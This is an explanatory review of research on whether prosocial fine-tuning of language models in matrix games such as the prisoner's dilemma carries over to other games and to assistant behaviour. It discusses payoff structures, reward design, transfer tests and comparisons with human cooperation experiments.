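# Does Cooperation Trained in One Game Carry Over to Other Games and to Ordinary Assistant Behavior?

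## Cooperation games, prosocial fine-tuning and degrees of transfer

Prosocial fine-tuning further trains a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, by rewarding or demonstrating choices that benefit others as well as the model's own side. Researchers have mostly tried it on small games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. These games take little computing power to run, a program can score every move, and researchers can compare the results with decades of experiments on human players.

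In a typical case, a researcher trains a model on thousands of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a scoring rule that favors cooperation, until the model cooperates nearly every time. Someone then asks the model to split $100 with a stranger, set the price of a product that one rival also sells, or advise a user who wants to leave a business partner with a shared debt. The training may have produced a tendency to act for joint benefit, which could change these answers too, or it may only have taught the model which word to print when it sees a payoff table.

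What counts as cooperating also differs between these tasks. Splitting money generously costs the giver money. Two sellers who cooperate keep prices high at their customers' expense. A request for advice has no second player, only a user and an absent partner.

### The games

In a matrix game each player picks one of a few actions, and a table gives both players' payoffs. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model on this version, with the model's own points first in each cell:

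| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

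Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation (4 here), and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff (0). Each player gets R, the reward (3), if both cooperate, and P, the punishment (1), if both defect. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever story goes with it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. In one of the entry's examples, two robbers each decide whether to confess. In another, two people each own a cap in the color the other prefers, and each decides whether to keep it or give it away.

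The ordering of the payoffs is the game's payoff structure, and a different ordering makes a different problem.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so the difficulty is trusting the partner rather than resisting a temptation to defect. In chicken, also called hawk-dove or snowdrift, players are tempted to defect against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result, worse even than giving way to a defector. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* notes that the game has been used as a metaphor for the nuclear stalemate. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. Both would rather attend either concert together than go separately, and neither joint choice is more cooperative than the other.

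Tennant and colleagues used all three as held-out games, which are used for testing and do not appear in the training data. They added a fourth, defective coordination, in which the action in the "defect" position gives both players their highest payoff. The payoffs, with C for cooperate and D for defect, were as follows.

| Game | Both C | C against D | D against C | Both D | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
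| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | T > R > P > S |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | R > T > P > S |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | T > R > S > P |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | differs by player |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | P > R > T = S |

Other studies use games in which players choose how to divide money or how much to invest. Milinski (2026) gives the standard rules in *Economic Games*. In the public goods game, members of a group contribute to a fund, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. With four players, someone who contributes $10 gets $5 of it back, so the group gains and the contributor loses. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives more than was sent and decides how much to return. Milinski reports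 that in experiments 20% to 50% of receivers returned nothing.

In both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, one player proposes how to divide a sum. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. Student players offer about 40%, and their partners usually reject offers below 30%, so a generous offer may only be an attempt to avoid rejection. In the dictator game, the recipient has to accept any offer, so fear of rejection can't explain a generous one.

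### Repeated play and tit-for-tat

The argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the players meeting only once, which game theorists call one-shot play. If the same two players meet again and remember what happened, each can respond to a defection by defecting later, so cooperation can be the better choice.

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit computer strategies for a tournament of the repeated game. The winner among 14 entries was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod ran the tournament again with 62 participants who knew that result, and, as Milinski recounts, tit-for-tat won again.

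Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, while one who always defects earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). So a player who cares only about its own score still has good reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat for most of the game. Tennant and colleagues used tit-for-tat as their main training opponent, and cooperation with such an opponent is weak evidence of concern for its payoff.

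The usual definition of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma adds the condition 2R > T + S, as in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. When interpreting the experiments, it also matters whether the players know when the game ends. If they do, neither can be punished later for defecting in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) states that there will be ten rounds and which round it is, while the prompt that Tennant and colleagues wrote gives only the two players' previous moves.

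### How researchers train the models

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and fine-tuning adjusts those numbers after the main training is over. The model before this adjustment is the base model. (Elsewhere the phrase often means a model with no instruction training at all; the base models here are usually finished chat assistants.)

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with desired answers, which makes those answers more likely. An answer can be a move alone or can include written reasoning that leads to the move. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used training data built from game payoffs to produce two variants of one model, a self-interested *homo economicus* and a *homo moralis* with moral preferences.

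Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The model produces its own answer, a program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule, or reward, therefore carries the whole lesson. Take a round in which the other player cooperated last time and cooperates again now, and compare three rewards from Tennant and colleagues:

- The selfish reward is the model's own points, so defecting scores 4 and cooperating scores 3.
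- The utilitarian reward adds both players' points. Defecting scores 4 and cooperating scores 6.
- The deontological reward, after the branch of ethics that judges acts by rules, is a fine of 3 for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. Defecting scores −3 and cooperating scores 0.

The same prompt can thus push a model in opposite directions, depending on the scoring. Tennant and colleagues also subtracted 6 points for any answer outside the two permitted moves. The moves appeared in the prompt as the action tokens "action1" and "action2", labels that stood in for the moves, with no mention of cooperation or prisoners. The model had to answer with the token alone, so the reward depended only on the move and not on any stated reason for it. Training on written reasoning shapes the explanation as well as the choice, and this difference could plausibly affect how far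 the behavior spreads.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many researchers train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The original weights stay fixed while training adjusts a small set of added ones. For a weight table of 2,000 by 2,000 numbers, a rank-64 adapter consists of two thin tables, 2,000 by 64 and 64 by 2,000, whose product is added to the original. Training then adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Tennant and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, adjusting about 5% as many parameters as the model contains. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy.

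### Degrees of transfer

Transfer is a change in behavior on tasks that were not in the training data, measured against the same model before training. Tests of transfer use prompts that range from closely resembling the training prompt to sharing almost nothing with it.

The smallest step is to reword the same game, changing the labels, layout or story but keeping the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues replaced "action1" and "action2" with "action3" and "action4". *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) went further from an abstract payoff table by collecting scenarios written by crowdworkers and language models, each with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In one, two rival coasts each decide whether to attack the other. If a model still cooperates after a rewording, its cooperation does not depend on the exact words of its training prompt. This is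 a modest finding, since the right answer has not changed.

A slightly larger step is to keep the game but change its payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten should make no difference, but other changes can matter. With T = 10, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs are still ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but two players who take turns defecting in a repeated game average 5 points a round, against 4 for steady cooperation. A model that takes joint gain into account therefore has a reason to play differently here, unlike one that cooperates whenever it sees a payoff table.

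A game with a different payoff structure, such as the stag hunt or chicken, is a harder test of transfer because the move that looks cooperative may now be safe, reduce the player's own payoff or, as in defective coordination, harm both players. The public goods, trust, ultimatum and dictator games also belong in this group when the training game was a prisoner's dilemma. In these games the player also chooses an amount of money instead of one of two labels, so a learned preference for one label does not apply.

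An open-ended simulation has no payoff table. The model bargains, trades or sets prices over many turns, often in free text, and the researcher scores the outcome. In the repeated pricing test in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, for example, two sellers set prices over many rounds, and the researcher measures how far the prices rise above the competitive level. Anyone running such a test has to decide whether to count the rival's benefit or the customers'.

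Dialogue with no game in it is furthest from the training prompt. It includes questionnaires, moral dilemmas, safety benchmarks and ordinary requests for help. The same 2025 study tested its fine-tuned models on the Moral Machine, a set of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. These questions contain nothing like a payoff table and no opponent whose move the model could copy.

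Some tests fall between these degrees. Tennant and colleagues also gave their models prompts that mention a game and offer "action3" and "action4" but state no payoffs. A change in the answers to these prompts is closer to transfer to a reworded game than to transfer to dialogue, because the model still chooses between two labels and has almost no other information. It is also hard to call either choice cooperative when neither affects anyone.

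The degrees of transfer measure distance from the training prompt, but success at a far degree does not guarantee success at nearer ones. For example, fine-tuning might make an assistant's advice sound kinder without changing how it plays the stag hunt, so a claim about one degree needs a test at that degree.

### Why the base model comes first

Measuring the effect of cooperation training requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model. Suppose that a fine-tuned model cooperates in 90% of stag hunt rounds. If the base model cooperated in 40%, training raised the rate by 50 percentage points. If the base model already cooperated in 88%, training added 2 points, which may be noise. Both models also have to face the same prompts and opponents, because a model that copies its partner's moves will look cooperative against a cooperator and hostile against a defector.

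This precaution matters because untuned models play differently from one another. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found all three more inclined to cooperate than people in earlier experiments. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by the other player. The models in that study did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma family, which reward self-interest, and poorly in games that require coordination. A model's base rate in one payoff structure is therefore a poor predictor of its base rate in another.

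Models also respond to wording. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) tested each model 300 times on all 20 combinations of four games and five settings, such as a business meeting, a diplomatic exchange and a chat between friends. GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the game. It cooperated in two games and defected in the other two, almost regardless of setting. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting, and it mostly defected, even in a game where cooperating was best both for itself and for the two players together. *Nicer Than Humans* had found GPT-3.5 cooperative. The two findings need not contradict each other, because the studies used different prompts and *Nicer Than Humans* used repeated play, but the cooperation rate from either study would have been a poor prediction for the other.

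Even the layout of the payoffs can matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* presents payoffs as sentences because Akata and colleagues had found that sentences produce fewer distortions than a table does. Its main finding is that models from several companies and generations have grown alike in competitive play but still differ in how often they cooperate. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and found them already nice, quick to retaliate and generous, traits that tend to win such tournaments. If a fine-tuning study started from models like these and found the same traits afterwards, that would not be evidence that the training produced them.

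A high starting rate of cooperation also makes transfer hard to detect. A model that cooperates in 97% of rounds before training can gain at most 3 percentage points, so a researcher who finds no gain cannot tell whether the training failed to transfer or the rate was already too high to show an effect. Games in which the base model often defects, or in which cooperation is the wrong choice and the rate should fall, make better tests. Untuned models can also behave unexpectedly outside matrix games. In the pricing simulation, untuned GPT-4o set prices close to a monopolist's.

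## What separates a cooperative disposition from a memorized policy

A model that cooperates after training on the prisoner's dilemma may have learned a cooperative disposition, a tendency to choose actions because they benefit others or the group as a whole, regardless of labels, layout or setting. Or it may have learned a memorized policy, which maps some feature of the training prompt, such as a label or a table position, to an action. Both can produce identical moves during training, so distinguishing them requires testing the model on tasks outside the training data.

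The training prompt that Tennant and colleagues wrote makes a cooperative disposition hard to tell apart from a memorized policy. In every round, "action1" meant cooperate, and the cooperative move filled the top row of the payoff table. The researchers shuffled the order in which the sentences around the table listed the two moves, so a model could not succeed by choosing the first one mentioned, but they did not change the table's layout. Under the utilitarian reward, which was the sum of both players' points, cooperating also scored higher than defecting whatever the other player did. A model could therefore have earned the highest available reward by always printing "action1" without reading the payoffs.

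### What the training may have taught

The narrowest possibility is that the model has learned to prefer a label, either "action1" or perhaps the lower-numbered of any two actions. A preference for a table position is nearly as narrow. A model with this preference chooses the top row regardless of what it contains.

The model could also have learned to choose whichever action people call cooperative. Tennant and colleagues left words like "cooperation" out of their training prompt to keep the model from retrieving stock answers about a famous game. This makes such learning less likely in their study, though a model might still recognize the game from its payoffs. Such learning is a serious possibility in studies whose prompts name the moves.

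The model may instead have learned to copy its partner's last move. The deontological penalty for defecting against a partner who just cooperated doesn't favor this policy over always cooperating, because neither policy incurs it.

A model may instead have learned to read the payoffs, estimate what its partner will do, and choose the action with the highest expected combined payoff. That would be a cooperative disposition, at least within games. Finally, the training may have changed the model's general character, so that it also considers other people more in advice and conversation.

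The table below gives each account's prediction for a model trained on the prompt described above. In the swapped-label column, "action1" now means defect, but the cooperative payoffs stay in the top row. In the reversed-table column, the labels keep their meanings, but the cooperative payoffs move to the bottom row.

| What the model learned | Labels swapped | Table reversed | Defective coordination | Partner always defects | Splitting $100 with a stranger |
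|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the label "action1" | Defects | Cooperates | Chooses the worse action | Cooperates | No prediction |
| Choose the top row | Cooperates | Defects | Chooses the worse action | Cooperates | No prediction |
| Choose what people call cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Chooses the worse action, if the prompt calls it cooperating | Cooperates | No prediction |
| Copy the partner | Copies | Copies | Copies | Defects | No prediction |
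| Maximize joint payoff | Cooperates | Cooperates | Chooses the better action | Cooperates | Indifferent |
| Care more about others in general | Cooperates | Cooperates | Chooses the better action | Uncertain | Gives more |

The entry in the last column is "indifferent" because the total stays at $100 however the giver divides it. A player who cares only about the total therefore has no reason to prefer one split over another. Generosity in the dictator game requires some concern for the recipient or for fairness. The public goods game is a better test of concern for the total because contributions grow before the group shares them.

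Real models may also mix these policies, following the payoffs in some prompts and the label in others. Results are therefore usually percentages between the predictions of two policies.

### A worked example with a random partner

Tennant and colleagues tested their trained models on five games against a partner that moved at random. If the partner cooperates half the time and the model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the two players together earn 3 + 3 = 6 points in half the rounds and 0 + 4 = 4 in the other half, an average of 5. If the model defects, they earn 4 + 0 = 4 or 1 + 1 = 2, an average of 3.

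In defective coordination, the same calculation favors defecting instead. Cooperating yields either 1 + 1 = 2 points or 0, an average of 1, while defecting yields either 0 or 4 + 4 = 8, an average of 4. The averages for all five games are as follows.

| Game | Joint points if the model cooperates | Joint points if it defects | Its own points if it cooperates | Its own points if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
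| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

A model that always cooperates and a model that maximizes joint payoff behave identically in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. In Bach or Stravinsky the two actions are worth the same, so either choice is consistent with maximizing joint payoff. Only the defective coordination game distinguishes the two policies. Without that game, a researcher could report cooperation in three new games even if the model had learned only to choose the top row.

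The last two columns show why defective coordination is not enough by itself. A selfish model also defects in that game, because defecting earns it 2 points instead of 0.5. Defecting there is evidence of concern for the joint payoff only if the same model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, where its own score favors defection. The prompt complicates this comparison, because the model is asked which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points". A model that takes this to mean its own score and simply follows the instruction would defect in both games.

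The calculation also assumes that the model expects a random partner, although the prompt gives only each player's last move. If the partner cooperates with probability p, then in defective coordination cooperating yields 2p joint points on average and defecting yields 8(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 0.8. After the partner cooperates, a model could reasonably choose "cooperate" if it predicted that the partner was very likely to do so again. Rounds that follow a defection by the partner therefore give clearer evidence.

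Chicken can also distinguish a model that maximizes joint payoff from one that always cooperates, if the partner cooperates reliably. When the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields an expected 5 − p joint points and defecting yields 5p, so defecting is better when p is above 5/6. If the partner is certain to cooperate, a model that maximizes joint payoff should defect and collect 4 points while its partner gets 1, for a total of 5 instead of 4.

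### The tests and their limits

A cooperative disposition should survive changes to a task that don't affect who gets what. The label-swap test makes one such change by keeping the training labels but exchanging their meanings, so that "action1" now means defect. A model that still cooperates is not simply attached to the word, but it may be choosing the top row, since Tennant and colleagues kept the cooperative payoffs there. Failing the test doesn't rule out a cooperative disposition either. After a thousand training episodes in which "action1" meant cooperate, a model may rely on that meaning much as it would on the meaning of a familiar word. The swap did change the behavior of Tennant and colleagues' models, which is evidence that much of the learned behavior, though perhaps not all of it, depended on the label.

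New labels avoid this conflict, but their order can still hint at which action is which. Tennant and colleagues suggest that their models may have matched "action3" to "action1" because each has the lower number of its pair. Labels with no natural order, such as two made-up words assigned at random, would remove this clue.

Reordering the table tests whether a model prefers a particular position. A two-by-two table has four arrangements, and the one furthest from training reverses both rows and columns, moving the "3, 3" from the top left to the bottom right. A model that cooperates in all four has not merely learned to choose a row, but it may still be following the labels, so researchers should change the labels and the layout both separately and together.

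A model that does well in a game where the cooperative label is harmful, such as defective coordination, is not simply cooperating every time. It could still be using a shortcut such as "choose the row containing the best pair of equal numbers". This shortcut picks the row with 3, 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 4, 4 in the stag hunt, 2, 2 in chicken and 4, 4 in defective coordination, all of which are right against a random partner. The shortcut would fail in chicken against a reliable cooperator, because the highest total there comes from unequal payoffs.

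Pairing a model with a partner who always defects can show whether the model copies its partner or cooperates unconditionally. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always cooperates with such a partner earns nothing, and its partner earns 40 points. A model that plays tit-for-tat earns 9, and its partner earns 13. Unconditional cooperation produces the larger total, 40 points against 22, but many people would call it gullible and consider tit-for-tat the better kind of cooperation. The test can therefore identify which policy a model follows, but not which policy is more cooperative. It also can't separate a habit of copying from a considered policy of reciprocity. That would require a case where the two differ, such as a partner who defected by accident and apologized.

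Varying the payoffs can show how much weight a model puts on its partner's points. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, cooperating always loses the model 1 point and gives its partner 3. A player who values the partner's points at more than a third of its own should therefore cooperate in a one-shot game. If the payoffs become 3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 and 0 for defecting against a cooperator, and 2 each for mutual defection, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating now loses 2 points to give 3, and the threshold rises to two thirds. A model that cooperates less as it stands to lose more is responding to the payoffs. A model that keeps cooperating nearly 100% of the time could care strongly about its partner or be ignoring the payoffs, so the test should continue until cooperating loses the model more points than its partner gains.

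Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change either threshold. As a human comparison, *Humans expect generosity* reports that the size of the stake did not affect how much generosity people expected from others in the dictator game, although expecting a gift is different from giving one.

A stricter test removes the game vocabulary. Tennant and colleagues wrote a prompt in which "action3" meant cleaning the house with a flatmate and "action4" meant waiting for the flatmate to clean alone. The prompt has no points or table, so cooperation cannot depend on the position of a payoff. It can still depend on the numbering of the labels, and the researchers note that textbooks often explain the prisoner's dilemma through everyday examples, so the story may be familiar from the model's original training. The prompt also doesn't specify how much each flatmate minds cleaning, which makes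 either answer hard to score.

All of these tests need a control, a copy of the same base model fine-tuned for equally long, in the same format, on neutral data. The control might receive a reward for any permitted move. The untuned Gemma model had trouble producing either permitted move, so comparing it with a trained model mixes learning to cooperate with learning to answer in the required form. A control separates these two effects and also accounts for any general disruption from training. It can rule out fine-tuning itself as the source of the effect, but it can't identify what the cooperative training taught.

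If a model trained on cooperative rewards and one trained on selfish rewards differ on a new task, that difference alone doesn't show whether the cooperative training raised cooperation, the selfish training lowered it, or both.

### How far cooperation carries over in people

Studies of human players give some idea of how much consistency to expect. In 2014 Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand reported that people who cooperate in one economic game tend to cooperate in others, and they named this tendency the "cooperative phenotype". Their participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Rand told Yale Daily News that the study did not address how much of the tendency comes from genes and how much from a person's environment.

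*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In these games, players had no reputation to protect, so generosity could not be an investment in later rounds. In the American sample of 582 people, the correlation between giving in the dictator game and contributing to a public good was 0.31, similar to the 2014 result. In Norway it was 0.22. The correlation between the Norwegian dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma run about four months later was only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

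These correlations are weak by most standards. A correlation of 0.31 means that choices in one game account for about 10% of the variation in choices in the other. A single choice is a noisy measurement, so the underlying connection is probably stronger, but someone who gives generously in one game can easily be stingy in the next.

Differences between extreme groups were clearer. Both studies sorted people by their first-round choices and measured how much they cooperated later. Among the Americans from the 2014 study, those who had given nothing in both the dictator and public goods games later cooperated 21% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money and about 60% for those who had given everything. The Norwegian figures were similar, except that those who had given nothing cooperated about 30% of the time. In both countries, willingness to punish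 others was mostly unrelated to cooperation, so even in people the tendency to cooperate does not extend to everything that looks socially minded. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* tested the same participants in ten situations, including generosity, trust, coordination and free-riding, and again found that individuals behaved fairly consistently.

Correlations like these show that some people are more cooperative than others, but not whether experience in one game changes behavior in another. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this directly in *Habits of Virtue* (2016), using a design much closer to a fine-tuning experiment. They randomly assigned sessions of participants to one of two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first, each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round, so pairs played eight rounds on average and cooperation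 was advantageous. In the second, the chance was only 1 in 8 and exploiting a cooperator earned 6 points instead of 5, so cooperation could not be sustained. After about 50 rounds, everyone played four one-shot games with anonymous partners.

The training worked, as the 44 participants in the cooperative version cooperated in about 71% of rounds and the other 52 in about 15%. The groups then behaved differently in the one-shot games, where neither had a selfish reason to give money in the dictator game or return it in the trust game.

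| One-shot choice | After the cooperative version | After the uncooperative version |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Contributed to the public good | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game | 38.3% | 35.0% |

The experiment used several of the safeguards described above. Participants saw the two moves as "A" and "B", and most of the later choices were amounts of money, so a learned preference for "A" could not explain the result. Earnings could not explain it either, because Peysakhovich and Rand gave the uncooperative group a larger starting sum, and that group finished the first phase slightly richer. In a further online experiment with 237 people, the dictator-game partner was an outsider who had not played the earlier games, so participants could not easily see the gift as repayment or guess the recipient's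 character from earlier partners. Participants again gave more after cooperative play, 27.4% against 16.5%.

The study otherwise has the same gaps as the work on language models. It had no group that started with neutral play, so the difference between the groups may come from cooperative experience making people kinder, uncooperative experience making them meaner, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand raise this problem and predict that Americans with no training would resemble the cooperative group. If they are right, most of the effect came from people learning to be less generous.

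Peysakhovich and Rand's explanation also somewhat complicates the distinction between a disposition and a habit. Participants took a quiz of three problems whose obvious answers are wrong. The effect of the earlier games appeared among the 65 people who got at least one problem wrong, but not among the 31 who got them all right. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that people learned a rule of thumb in a setting where it benefited them and then, unless they stopped to think, applied it where it didn't. So human cooperation can transfer broadly and still be a habit, but a habit of helping other people rather than of choosing a particular label or row.

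The carryover may not last. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments in which players moved from a repeated game that supported cooperation to one that did not. The players cooperated more at first, then quickly adapted to the new rules. A fine-tuned model's weights do not change during testing, so it can adapt only through what appears in its prompt, and a bad habit could persist longer.

### Dispositions that depend on context

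One could object that these tests set the wrong standard. Someone can be generous to friends and ruthless at poker without anyone doubting the generosity. The human correlations suggest that cooperative people are cooperative only in some games, and a model that cooperates in the stag hunt but sets high prices in a market may be no different. On this view, a model can have a cooperative disposition and still fail a test, because the disposition doesn't extend to every situation.

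The objection is right that transfer does not have to be complete, but behavior should change only with features of the context that give good reasons to act differently. A player can reasonably treat a friend and a poker opponent differently because the relationships differ and both poker players have agreed to a contest. Other good reasons include a partner's past defections, how much the player gives up by cooperating, and the presence of an outsider who would be harmed. Whether the cooperative payoffs appear in the top or bottom row is not a good reason, because the row does not affect what happens to anyone. A policy that changes with the row depends on the format, even if it also produces a lot of cooperation.

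Some changes in framing are ambiguous. A game set in a business meeting and one set in a chat between friends can have identical payoffs, but a reader might reasonably infer different expectations from each. Researchers can handle these cases by stating before the test which changes should alter the model's choice and which should not. Otherwise they can too easily explain any failure afterwards as sensitivity to context.

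People would not pass a strict version of this standard. Playing games with other people for less than 20 minutes changed how much participants gave an unrelated stranger, even though the games had no bearing on what the stranger deserved. Comparing the size of the changes therefore makes more sense than demanding perfect consistency. Suppose one model cooperates in 90% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, 85% after the table is reversed and 15% in defective coordination, while another cooperates in 90%, 30% and 88%. Neither is perfectly consistent, but the first model's choices mostly follow the payoffs and the second's mostly follow the layout.

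## Reinforcement learning on one game, tested on four others

Most of the examples so far use payoffs and rewards from Tennant and colleagues, who also tested directly whether cooperation learned in one matrix game carries over to others. They trained a model only on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then had it play the stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and defective coordination. Some of the trained behavior carried over, but further checks in the paper suggest that much of it depended on the labels and layout of the training prompt.

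### The training

The model, Gemma2-2b-it, trained for 1,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that changes a model in small steps so that one unusual batch of scores cannot alter it too much. Its opponent was either tit-for-tat or a second language model that was learning at the same time. The researchers ran each version five times, changing only the random seed, so that a lucky run would stand out.

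Three versions of the model matter for the tests. The selfish model was trained on its own points, the norm-trained model on the deontological fine, and the joint-payoff model on the utilitarian sum of both players' points.

The training prompts varied little, despite the number of episodes. Every prompt contained the same payoff table and each player's last move. Two players with two moves each make four possible histories, so the model kept seeing the same four situations, with only the order of some sentences changing. The adapter had on the order of 100 million parameters, far more than a model needs to store one answer for each situation.

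Under the joint-payoff reward, cooperating scored higher in all four of these situations. The norm's penalty applied only in the two where the partner had just cooperated. In the other two, either permitted move scored 0, so a norm-trained model's behavior after a partner's defection must come from the base model or carry over from the two situations the penalty covered.

Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on the selfish reward and then on a moral one, which undid the selfish strategy. They present this as a way to make a model unlearn bad behavior. It could be, but a model that had only switched from printing "action2" to printing "action1" would have produced the same results in the training game.

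### Moral regret

Tennant and colleagues compared the trained models across games using what they call moral regret, the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the model obtained. Lower regret is better. They calculated it separately for each moral reward, so a model can do well on the norm and badly on joint payoff.

Regret for joint payoff is easy to misjudge because its scale differs from game to game. The table below gives the average regret per round for three fixed strategies against a partner who cooperates half the time. The maximum is the highest joint payoff in each game's payoff table.

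| Game | Highest joint payoff | Regret if the player always cooperates | Regret if it always defects | Regret if it picks the better action for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of the five | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

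Even the player in the last column never reaches a regret of 0, because a random partner often puts the best cell out of reach. A regret of 4 is the best possible average in defective coordination, but in the stag hunt it is what a player choosing at random would get. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only within one game. Averages over games also make a player who always cooperates look too good. Its average is 2.7, closer to the ideal 2.1 than to the 3.5 of a player who always defects, because always cooperating hurts it only in defective coordination.

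Regret for the norm equals 3 points times the share of rounds in which the model defects against a partner who has just cooperated. The calculation does not use the game's payoffs, so against the same random partner, a player who always defects has a regret of 1.5 in every game, and a player who always cooperates has none.

The two measures therefore conflict in defective coordination. Always choosing "defect" is better for both sides, but it gives a norm regret of 1.5, the worst that a fixed strategy can get, because the partner has often just "cooperated". Always choosing "cooperate" gets a perfect score on the norm but leaves both sides poorer.

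### Results on the four held-out games

With the new labels and a random partner, the norm-trained model rarely defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The joint-payoff model cooperated almost everywhere, including in defective coordination, where cooperating lowers the joint payoff it was trained to increase.

In a blog post about the paper, Tennant and colleagues say the norm-trained policy generalized better across the four games than the one trained to raise the joint payoff. One possible reason is that the norm is easier to apply in a new game. It depends on the partner's last move, which every prompt states in the same way. Raising the joint payoff instead requires reading an unfamiliar table, adding pairs of numbers and guessing what the partner will do.

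Another possibility is that the norm is easier to satisfy by accident. A model that always cooperates, regardless of the prompt, has a norm regret of 0 in all five games but a high joint-payoff regret in defective coordination. The norm-trained model could therefore appear to generalize better even if both models had learned only to always cooperate. The norm-trained model's behavior after a partner defects helps separate the two explanations. If it cooperates as often after defection as after cooperation, its low regret is not evidence that it attends to the partner's move.

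The joint-payoff model's result in defective coordination is harder to explain away. The only things the action it chose there shares with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma are the lower-numbered label and the top row of the table. A model that keeps choosing that action is following its position rather than the payoffs. A partner who has cooperated may do so again, which would justify some of these choices, but the model cooperated almost everywhere, including in rounds that followed a defection.

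The joint-payoff model did behave well in the other three games. The training succeeded if the aim is a model that cooperates in social dilemmas whose layout resembles the training prompt. But only one game separates a concern for joint payoff from a habit of cooperating, and its result suggests that the model learned the habit.

### Swapped labels and a reversed table

Tennant and colleagues then ran a label-swap test, which went back to the training labels but switched their meanings. The selfish reward had taught some models to answer with the label for defecting. When that label meant cooperating, these models still chose it often enough to score well on measures of morality, although no one had rewarded them for helping anyone.

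The result matters for the moral models too. Moral regret measures moves, so a model that has never had a moral reward can get a low regret because of how the actions happen to be labeled. A low regret for the norm-trained model in the held-out games could therefore also have more than one cause. The selfish models are useful here because their moves look moral even though their reward was selfish.

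Long training may have made the labels work like familiar words, which would excuse some of this. But the prompt stated the new payoffs every time, so the models ought to have adjusted. Instead, they gave the payoffs less weight than the label.

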